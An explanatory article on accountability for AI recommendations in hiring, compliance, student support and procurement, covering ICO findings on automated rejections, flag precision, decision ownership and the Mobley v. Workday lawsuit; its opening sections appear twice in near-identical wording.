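# AI recommendations in hiring, student support, compliance and procurement: who is responsible for the decision

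## How a recommendation becomes a decision, and what a responsibility pathway is

Organisations use AI to rank job applicants, identify students who may need help, flag files for compliance review, and assess contracts and bids. In most of these settings, the software produces a recommendation, which may be a score, rank, flag, label or written finding. It goes to a person who is meant to make the decision, such as a recruiter, school counsellor, bank compliance analyst or procurement officer. Although that person is formally in charge, the recommendation often shapes the outcome and sometimes settles it, which makes it hard to tell who decided and who should answer for a mistake.

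An AI recommendation tool usually involves two organisations, the vendor that builds or sells it and the deployer that uses it in its own decisions. The decision owner is the named person or body that has authority over the decision and must answer for it. A responsibility pathway is a written statement of what the AI is used for in a decision, who steps in and when, and who answers for the result.

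SHRM, a professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed people working in HR in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in HR, most commonly for recruiting (27%). Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in HR. SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and did not weight the answers, so small differences are not very reliable. The survey does not measure AI use in student support, procurement or compliance work in general, so evidence for those fields has to come from individual cases.

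### One file, from input to appeal

In March 2026 the Information Commission's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on automated hiring. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. This section follows one of those applications.

The applicant provides the input by filling in a form and then taking an online assessment of personality traits that the company thinks desirable. The applicant may first have to answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, and a disqualifying answer ends the application. The ICO does not count this filter as a decision by the system, because the software only applies a fixed rule that a person set beforehand.

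The software analyses the applicant's answers and computes a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter has set for features such as adaptability or resourcefulness. A threshold score then separates cases that get different treatment. According to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a high score may lead to an interview, and a score below the threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter sees the application. If the employer does not reject applicants automatically, the score still affects the file's place in the hiring manager's queue. The manager may or may not review the file before the decision is made.

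The last two steps are notice and appeal. When no real person took part in a decision, the employer should tell the applicant so and explain how the tool works. The applicant can then ask how the employer reached the result, give their side, and have a person review the decision. An applicant who does not know that software rejected them has little reason to appeal. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to give this notice, and that some employers only pointed to a third party's policy.

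The chain is much the same in the other fields, but it harms different people. In hiring, the people at the bottom of the list, whose files nobody reads, lose out. In compliance, the people at the top bear the burden, since a flag can lead to an investigation or a frozen payment. In student support, a high risk score should lead to help, so a student whose file goes unread may miss help they needed.

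### Where the recommendation settles the outcome

A hiring tool can in effect make a decision even when a manager has the final say. Most employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose by hand who went forward, but the evidence in the chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* suggests otherwise. In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, while the green candidates got a human judgement from the same manager. The employer never adopted a policy of letting software reject people,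 but it had many files to review and the colours showed the manager where to start.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with more than 30 employers that had volunteered. It did not audit them or examine what happened to applicants. Employers that volunteer are probably more careful than most, so there is little reason to think the habit is rarer elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported fully automating rejections.

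The design of a screen can have a similar effect. Privacy International, a campaign group, studied disclosed documents about an algorithm that the UK's Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. It reports that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group is a party to the dispute, having filed a *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the ICO on 18 August 2025. Requiring reasons only for rejections means that accepting is always less work, though there is a sensible motive for asking officials to explain departures from a recommendation. It also leaves the decision record incomplete. The record should hold the AI output, what the reviewer saw and did, and the reason given. Without a reason for each acceptance,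 nobody can later tell whether the official considered the recommendation or accepted it automatically.

Summaries carry a related risk, because a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. A 2025 London School of Innovation (LSI) article, *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation*, describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a credit team uses AI summaries of applicants to decide 10 to 20 percent faster, then struggles to defend an unusual rejection because nobody properly recorded the reasoning. In the other, a procurement team accepts automated risk scores for suppliers and rarely grants exceptions because the human route is slow. These cases show how a recommendation could become a decision, but not how often this happens.

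Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that people who use AI also feel less responsible for the consequences. How strongly the bias affects recruiters has to be tested by experiment. Automation bias would explain why a manager reads a file and goes along with a bad score. It does not explain why the red files go unread, because even a very sceptical manager with the same workload might not read them. Training reviewers to distrust the machine therefore addresses only part of the problem.

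Meaningful human review is review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), spells out something close to this for British data protection law ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where that can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
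- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about every person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions between them get no review. The work people did to design the tool and set its weights does not count either, because they did it long before this applicant's case arose. The list does not mention time, which a manager facing thousands of applications lacks most. An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. It may let the software decide if it gives applicants notice, a way to challenge the decision, and human review on request. Many employers had not put those safeguards in place because they did not think the software was deciding anything. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce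 An AI Code* reports that the guidance was still a draft when consultation closed on 29 May 2026. In *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, the ICO still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### How often a flag is right

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can receive mostly false alarms when serious problems are rare. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 files through a tool that looks for serious problems, and 1% of the files have one. If the tool catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reviewer receives 80 files with a serious problem and 495 without one.

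| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real problem | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The 495 are false positives: cases the AI flags that turn out not to be what it was looking for. Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly are what it was looking for, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Roughly six flags in seven are wrong. In general, if *b* is the share of files with a problem, *c* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of sound files that it wrongly flags, then

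precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The *b* in this formula is easy to overlook, but it strongly affects precision. If 10% of the files had problems, the same tool would produce 800 true flags and 450 false ones, and its precision would be 64%. A vendor can therefore truthfully report the same catch rate and false-alarm rate to two deployers, even though the tool's flags will be far less reliable for one of them. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The tool in the table classifies about 95% of files correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

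A flag raises the chance of a problem from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7, which is a good reason to open the file but a poor reason to act against the person in it. A reviewer who confirms every flag wrongs 495 people. A reviewer who is tired of false alarms and clears every flag unread is right 86% of the time, which may well feel like good judgement, but misses all 80 real problems among the flags. At twenty minutes a file, the 575 flags take about 190 hours, close to five weeks of one person's work. If the agency has budgeted one week, each file gets about four minutes. The 20 problems that the tool missed are among the 9,425 unflagged files, which nobody has a reason to open.

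If the agency raised the threshold, it would flag fewer problem-free files but miss more real problems, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real problem it catches.

### Whose decision it is

That is a value judgement, and the reviewer at the end of the chain has usually had no part in it. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that decision-support tools make it difficult to say whose value judgements a decision reflects, a problem of "decision ownership". Ownership depends on attributability, which concerns whose decision it was. Zeiser separates this from accountability, which concerns whom to blame or punish, and answerability, which concerns who can explain and justify the decision. The answers to these three questions can differ, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's choice, or when a user who relied negligently on an opaque tool deserves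 blame for a decision she cannot explain.

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with many applications for one job. When she reads the applications herself, she weighs diversity against team spirit and specialist skill, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. The choice is hers because it expresses those judgements. Then she starts using a tool that ranks the candidates. She broadly understands it, but she doesn't know how it weighs experience against education or how it handles her commitment to gender balance. If she follows the ranking, values she never endorsed influence the choice, so the decision is less her own. This is true even if the ranking contains no factual error, and even if the tool's weights happen to match hers, since she didn't know what they were.

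Zeiser considers three remedies. The vendor could make the tool's values visible so that the user can endorse or reject them, but current explanation methods help only partly, because they can show which inputs drove a result but not whether those inputs should have counted. The vendor could also let users adjust the values. Finally, the tool could try to leave values out by describing a case without recommending anything. Zeiser argues that this falls short, because even a psychological profile that contains no hiring recommendation depends on somebody's choices about what to measure, which data to collect and what standard of fairness, if any, to apply.

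One objection is that everyone relies on other people's judgements, as a doctor does when she trusts studies she did not run. Zeiser grants this, but replies that machine learning involves value choices at many steps, some of which rest on developers' intuition and are never formally written down. Zeiser treats ownership as a matter of degree and leaves open which decisions need it. A harder objection, and I think a more important one for organisations, is that employers often do not want the reviewer's personal values in the decision at all.

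## How a recommendation becomes a decision, and what a responsibility pathway is

Organisations use AI to rank job applicants, identify students who may need help, flag files for compliance review, and assess contracts and bids. In most of these settings, the software gives a recommendation in the form of a score, rank, flag, label or written finding to the person who is meant to decide. That person may be a recruiter, a school counsellor, a bank's compliance analyst or a procurement officer. They are formally in charge, but the recommendation often shapes the outcome and sometimes settles it, which makes it hard to tell who decided and who should answer for a mistake.

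Usually one organisation, the vendor, builds or sells the AI tool, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own decisions. The decision owner is the named person or body that has authority over the decision and must answer for it. For an AI-supported decision, a responsibility pathway sets out in writing what the organisation uses the AI for, who steps in and when, and who answers for the result.

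SHRM, a professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% had AI in their HR function, with recruiting the most common use, at 27%. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI in HR. SHRM did not weight the answers and gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, so small differences deserve little trust. The survey covers HR departments, so for student support, procurement and compliance work in general, one has to go by individual cases.

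### One file, from input to appeal

In March 2026 the Information Commission's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on automated hiring. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. This section follows one of those applications.

The applicant provides the input by filling in a form and then taking an online assessment of personality traits that the company thinks desirable. Before the assessment, the applicant may have to answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, and a wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not count this filter as a decision by the system, because the software only applies a fixed rule that a person set beforehand.

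The software analyses the answers and computes a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter has set for features such as being adaptable or resourceful. The score is then compared with a threshold, above or below which a case gets different treatment. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a sequence in which a high score may take the applicant to an interview, and a score below the threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter sees the application. Where the employer does not reject automatically, the score still affects the file's place in the hiring manager's queue. The manager may or may not review the file before the decision is made.

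The last two steps are notice and appeal. When no person took part in a decision, the employer should tell the applicant so and explain how the tool works. The applicant can then ask how the employer reached the result, give their side, and have a person review it. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to appeal. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to give applicants this notice and explanation, and that some employers only pointed to a third party's policy.

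The chain is much the same in the other fields, but different people are harmed. In hiring, it is the applicants at the bottom of the list, whose files nobody reads. In compliance, it is the people at the top, because a flag can lead to an investigation or a frozen payment. In student support, a high risk score should bring help, so a student whose file goes unread may have needed help and not received it.

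### Where the recommendation settles the outcome

Most employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The evidence in the chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* suggests otherwise. In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The green candidates got a human judgement from the same manager in the same process. The colours showed the manager where to start, and nothing in the example suggests that the employer ever chose to let software reject people.

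The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026. It did not audit them or examine what happened to applicants. But volunteers are probably the more careful employers, so there is little reason to think the habit is rarer elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

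The design of a screen can have a similar effect. Privacy International, a campaign group, studied disclosed documents about an algorithm that the UK's Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. It reports that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group is a party to the dispute, having filed a *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the ICO on 18 August 2025. There is a sensible motive for asking officials to explain departures from a recommendation, but if only departures need reasons, agreeing is always less work. The decision record should hold the AI output, what the reviewer saw and did, and the reason given. If acceptances have no recorded reason, nobody can later tell whether the official considered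 the recommendation or accepted it automatically.

Summaries carry a related risk, because a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (London School of Innovation, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a credit team uses AI summaries of applicants to decide 10 to 20 percent faster, then struggles to defend an unusual rejection because nobody properly recorded the reasoning. In the second, a procurement team accepts automated risk scores for suppliers and rarely grants exceptions because the human route is slow. The examples illustrate how a recommendation can become a decision, but not how often this happens.

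Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that people who use AI also feel less responsible for the consequences. How strongly the bias affects recruiters is a question for experiments. It would explain why a manager reads a file and still accepts a bad score, but not why the red files go unread, since even a sceptical manager with the same workload might not open them. Training reviewers to distrust the machine therefore addresses only part of the problem.

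Meaningful human review is review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), spells out something close to this for British data protection law ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where that can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
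- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about every person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions between them get no review. It is also not enough that people designed the tool and set its weights, because they did so long before this applicant's case arose. The list does not include time, which is what a manager facing thousands of applications lacks most.

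An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law, because it may let the software decide if it gives notice, allows challenges and provides human review on request. Many employers had not added these safeguards because they did not think the software was deciding anything. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, the regulator still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

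### How often a flag is right

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may face mostly false alarms when serious problems are rare. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 files through a tool that looks for serious problems, and 1% of the files have one. If the tool catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would flag 575 files, of which 80 would have a serious problem.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
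| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real problem | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The 495 are false positives: cases the AI flags that turn out not to be what it was looking for. Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly are what it was looking for, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Roughly six flags in seven are wrong. In general, if *b* is the share of files with a problem, *c* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of sound files that it wrongly flags, then

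precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision depends on *b*, which is easy to overlook. If 10% of the files had problems, the same tool would produce 800 true flags and 450 false ones, for a precision of 64%. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote the same catch rate and false-alarm rate to two deployers, even though a much larger share of one deployer's flags will be false. Overall accuracy is no better guide, because the tool in the table classifies about 95% of files correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%.

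A flag raises the chance of a problem from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7, which is a good reason to open the file but a poor reason to act against the person in it. A reviewer who confirms every flag wrongs 495 people. One who tires of false alarms and clears every flag unread will be right 86% of the time, which may feel like good judgement, but will let all 80 real problems through. At twenty minutes a file, reviewing the 575 flags takes about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of one person's work. If the agency has budgeted one week, each file gets about four minutes. The 20 problems the tool missed are among the 9,425 unflagged files, which nobody has a reason to open.

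If the agency raised the threshold, it would wrongly flag fewer files but miss more real problems, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real problem caught.

### Whose decision it is

That is a value judgement, and the final reviewer has often had no part in it. The philosopher Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that decision-support tools raise a problem of "decision ownership" because they make it difficult to say whose value judgements a decision reflects. Ownership depends on attributability, which concerns whose decision it was. Zeiser distinguishes this from accountability, which concerns whom to blame or punish, and answerability, which concerns who can explain and justify the decision. These can fall to different people, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's choice. A user who relied negligently on an opaque tool can also deserve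 blame for a decision she cannot explain.

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with many applications and one job to give. When she reads the applications herself, she weighs diversity against team spirit and specialist skill, likes a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. The choice is hers because it expresses those judgements. Suppose she then uses a tool that ranks the candidates. She broadly understands it, but she does not know how it weighs experience against education, or how her commitment to gender balance enters the ranking. If she follows the ranking, values she never endorsed have influenced the choice, and the decision is less her own. This is true even if the ranking contains no factual error. It is also true if the tool's weights happen to match hers, because she did not know what they were.

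Zeiser considers three remedies. First, developers could make the tool's values visible, so that the user can endorse or reject them. Current explanation methods help only partly, because they can show which inputs drove a result but not whether those inputs should have counted. Second, developers could let users adjust the values. Third, they could try to leave values out by building a tool that describes a case and recommends nothing. Zeiser argues that this third remedy falls short. A psychological profile of an applicant doesn't recommend whether to hire, but somebody still chose what to measure, which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply, if any.

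Zeiser grants that everybody relies on other people's judgements, as a doctor trusts studies she did not run, but replies that machine learning involves value choices at many steps, some of which rest on developers' intuition. Zeiser treats ownership as a matter of degree and leaves open which decisions need it. A harder objection is that an employer may not want the reviewer's personal values in the decision. Susan already judges on her company's behalf, and a benefits official who followed private convictions would be doing the job badly. Zeiser's point still holds if it is changed to require that somebody with authority in the organisation has seen the weights and the threshold and is willing to defend them. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) argues that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, even when they don't spare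 anyone a tragic choice or a psychological burden. That may be true of some decisions, but a rejected applicant still needs someone to appeal to.

Ownership in Zeiser's sense is different from being named the decision owner. Susan's company can name her in writing as the owner of the hire even if the hire reflects weights she never saw.

### The three parts of a pathway

The use case states the AI's purpose in one decision and the uses that the organisation excludes. The fit scores show what happens without one. In 2024 the ICO looked at developers of recruitment tools and noted that many had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions. Its later talks with employers suggest that some use the scores to make decisions anyway. If an employer had written down that the score sets the reading order and that nobody may reject an applicant on the score alone, the manager who clicks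 away the red files would be breaking a rule, and somebody could notice.

Escalation means passing a case to a person with more authority or expertise when a stated trigger is met. The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €825 million over events between 2018 and 2022, as Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (August 2026). Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that inflate a fare, and Uber temporarily suspended the accounts of some suspected drivers. Suspected fraud is an obvious trigger for sending a case to an investigator, but the regulator says Uber suspended these drivers without warning or human involvement. Uber says it will appeal. It also says that its policies include human reviews, that such suspensions were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivation.

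Ownership, the last part, means that someone owns the decision and knows it. Akwaowo, who works on AI governance at Royal Mail Group, describes an insurance-style claims process in which software takes in the information, assesses eligibility and replies within seconds. Without defined control points, it may approve or reject claims that nobody has validated, and accountability becomes "harder to locate" when a claimant objects. This is a practitioner's opinion, but SHRM's survey shows how the situation can arise in hiring. Legal and compliance departments most often lead AI governance (37%), and 52% of organisations leave HR out of their AI strategy, so the people who turn an applicant down may have had no say over the tool. LSI recommends naming individuals, including someone who owns the business outcome and someone who can pause the system, instead of setting up a committee.

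The ICO has set out similar requirements for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a call for evidence, opened on 8 October 2026, in which the ICO suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions. The ICO also expects approval thresholds proportionate to the harm the agent could do with personal data.

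## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for a rejected job application

Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued the software vendor Workday in a US federal court in February 2023 and did not sue any of the employers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software for human resources, payroll and purchasing, and many employers take job applications through it. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs this way and got none of them. He alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French news report from November 2026, describes the lawsuit as the first broad challenge to the algorithms behind AI screening software.

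Judge Rita Lin's orders so far deal with which claims are plausible enough to go forward and who may join the case. She has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

### One applicant, more than 100 rejections

Mobley's account appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked for Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the Internal Revenue Service and AT&T. His CV gives his graduation year, 1995, from which a recruiter or a program could guess his age. He also has anxiety and depression. Some employers give applicants a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on it.

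While working for Hewlett Packard on contract, Mobley applied there for a job that he says had the same requirements as his own. The company rejected him the next month. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. Lin found that they did. The employers had Workday in common, and she compared Mobley's record to that of 100 qualified applicants like him who were all rejected by a single employer.

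A run of rejections is stronger evidence of discrimination when qualified applicants succeed more often. In the ICO's example, a company received 100 applications for each place. If Mobley had a 1% chance at each job, he would have a 37% chance of 100 straight rejections without any discrimination. With a 5% chance at each job, that would fall to about 0.6%. The odds of passing a first screening should be better than the odds of getting the job, so repeated failure at that stage is more suspicious. But this arithmetic treats the applications as independent, and a weakness in a CV counts against every application. Workday has since said that Mobley and four people who joined him did not meet the minimum requirements for every job, and that their applications led to some interviews or offers. The rejections were a good reason to investigate the software, but they are weak evidence of what it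 did.

### Discrimination without intent

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer turns people away because of their race or age. Disparate impact requires no intent and occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage without adequate justification. Mobley has to show that there is a significant disparity and that a specific practice caused it.

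Suppose 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply for similar jobs, and a tool rates 200 of the older applicants and 300 of the younger ones as good matches. Even without a date of birth, the tool could have picked up something that goes with age, such as a graduation year or an outdated name for a skill. The disparity is 20% against 30%, and the challenged practice is the use of the tool. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the tool produced the gap, and the defendant could try to justify the practice, for instance as necessary for the job.

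In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that the software considers an applicant's qualifications and ignores protected characteristics such as race and age. This is a reasonable answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a much weaker one to a disparate impact claim, which depends on the software's effects. Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims in 2024 because he had alleged at most that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, and knowledge is not enough to show intent.

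Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley. President Trump has since issued an executive order against the use of disparate impact, at least by the EEOC, according to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory.

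### Why a vendor can be an agent

The federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer.

Lin rejected the employment agency theory. The statutes define an employment agency as one that regularly procures workers for employers or jobs for workers, and she took "procure" to mean finding them. Screening people who have already applied is not procuring in that sense, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply. He had already had one chance to add facts, so she dismissed the theory without giving him another.

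Lin accepted the agent theory. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and federal appeals courts in other regions had held that a third party can be liable as an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. In a 1982 case, a court held an outside administrator liable on this basis for a retirement plan that paid men more than women. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are also traditional employer functions, and that it does not matter whether the delegate uses software to perform them. Otherwise, she wrote, the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

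Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It relied on a 1993 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong anyway. The 1993 decision protected individual employees, who have limited resources and work under the close control of an employer that is already liable for their conduct. Workday is a company, and according to Mobley, its customers do not closely control its tools.

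At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable under Workday's reading of the law. This is the strongest argument for the agent theory, because the employer could not have discovered the harm by reading the vendor's description of the product.

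The theory does not make every software vendor an employer's agent. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and then removed everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider does not become an agent just because an employer sends rejections through it. Workday is different because its tools allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others, and do more than apply criteria that the employer set. Many tools fall in between. In the ICO's example, the recruiter chose the weights behind the "fit" score, which makes the software more like a spreadsheet than a tool that learns its own weights from past data. Lin's test resembles Zeiser's question about whose values a ranking reflects, although Lin was asking about legal liability.

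An employer remains liable for functions it delegates, even when the vendor is treated as its agent. Mobley must also still prove that Workday's customers delegated screening to it. He had separately accused Workday of helping its customers break California law. Lin dismissed that claim in 2024, partly because Mobley, who had received only rejections from the employers, had not alleged that any particular one discriminated.

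### The three disputed features

The plaintiffs now challenge Candidate Skills Match, which is part of Workday's own recruiting product, and Spotlight and Fetch, which came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Workday says each customer switches these features on and configures them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's latest court filings.

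| Feature | What the software does | What the recruiter gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and compares them | A label: strong, good, fair, low, pending or unable to score |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application matches the job requisition | An assessment of the applicant's fit |
| Fetch | Searches the employer's database of past applicants | Suggestions of people for an open job |

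A recruiter who sees a "low" label already has the application but may decide not to open it. Fetch can bring a past applicant to a recruiter's attention, but the people it passes over get no rejection and may never learn that there was a vacancy. Fetch also comes close to finding workers, which is what Lin said an employment agency does. She had dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency before the plaintiffs' case included Fetch.

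Workday says most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Boursorama. It also told the court that it does not recommend applicants, screen them out or assess their likely success. That is hard to reconcile with the marketing claim on its website, quoted in Mobley's complaint, that its product can cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin wrote that even if the software cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation, it can still take part in the decision. A "low" label could count as a refusal to recommend.

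### Who could join the age claim

That order, dated 16 May 2025, let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, people become plaintiffs in a collective action only if they opt in. The judge first applies a lenient test of whether the proposed members are in a similar position. If they pass, they can receive notice of the case. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to apply a stricter test and break up the group, which is called decertification.

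The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this as follows:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Lin left open whether labels such as "good" or "fair" count as recommendations. Applicants whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria are not members of the collective, even if the employer did this through Workday. Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might get notice, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period. Lin replied that a large number of alleged victims is no reason to withhold notice.

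The judge also addressed the objection that many members would not have got the job anyway. To seek an order stopping the practice, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though a member who wants damages may have to show more. The age claim is therefore about the score, and an applicant can have a claim even if the recruiter had other reasons to reject them.

In July 2025 the judge ruled that the collective included people scored by the HiredScore features, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, and she left that argument for the decertification stage.

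In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set up the opt-in process in its *Order Re Opt-In Plan*. Applicants filled in an online form listing the employers they had applied to through Workday. An independent administrator compared those names with Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features. Anyone who had applied to at least one of those customers could join. The parties would wait until after this step to ask the employers for the software's output on each person, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that the software had not recommended that person.

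The deadline to opt in was 7 March 2026, and more than 15,000 people joined. They had passed a check on the employer they applied to, but nobody had yet checked whether Workday's software had scored their applications.

### The ruling of 22 June 2026

By then the case had four named plaintiffs, Mobley, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, and had grown to include claims of sex discrimination and violations of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday asked Lin to dismiss parts of the new complaint. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, written by Maatman, Brown and Underwood for Duane Morris, summarises her ruling.

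The California claims survived. Workday had argued that the state's law could not apply to, for example, a Texan applying to a Texas employer for work in Texas. Lin replied that the relevant conduct was Workday's own. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, maintained and ran the tools from its California headquarters, and that the screening and rejections originated there. Applying California law to conduct inside the state is not extraterritorial, wherever the applicant lives. The trade publication HR Dive reports that Workday did not challenge the allegations about where it ran the tools.

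Workday also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this too, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an agent is directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. An applicant can therefore bring the California claim without first proving a case against the employer. This reasoning might not apply to a vendor that builds and runs its tools in another state.

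Hughes's disability claim also survived. She has had asthma and cancer, and alleges that hiring tools can use medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as a stand-in for illness. Lin dismissed Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the tools on its own applicants. She dismissed both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, and did not decide whether either was sound. Mobley's own federal claims proceeded.

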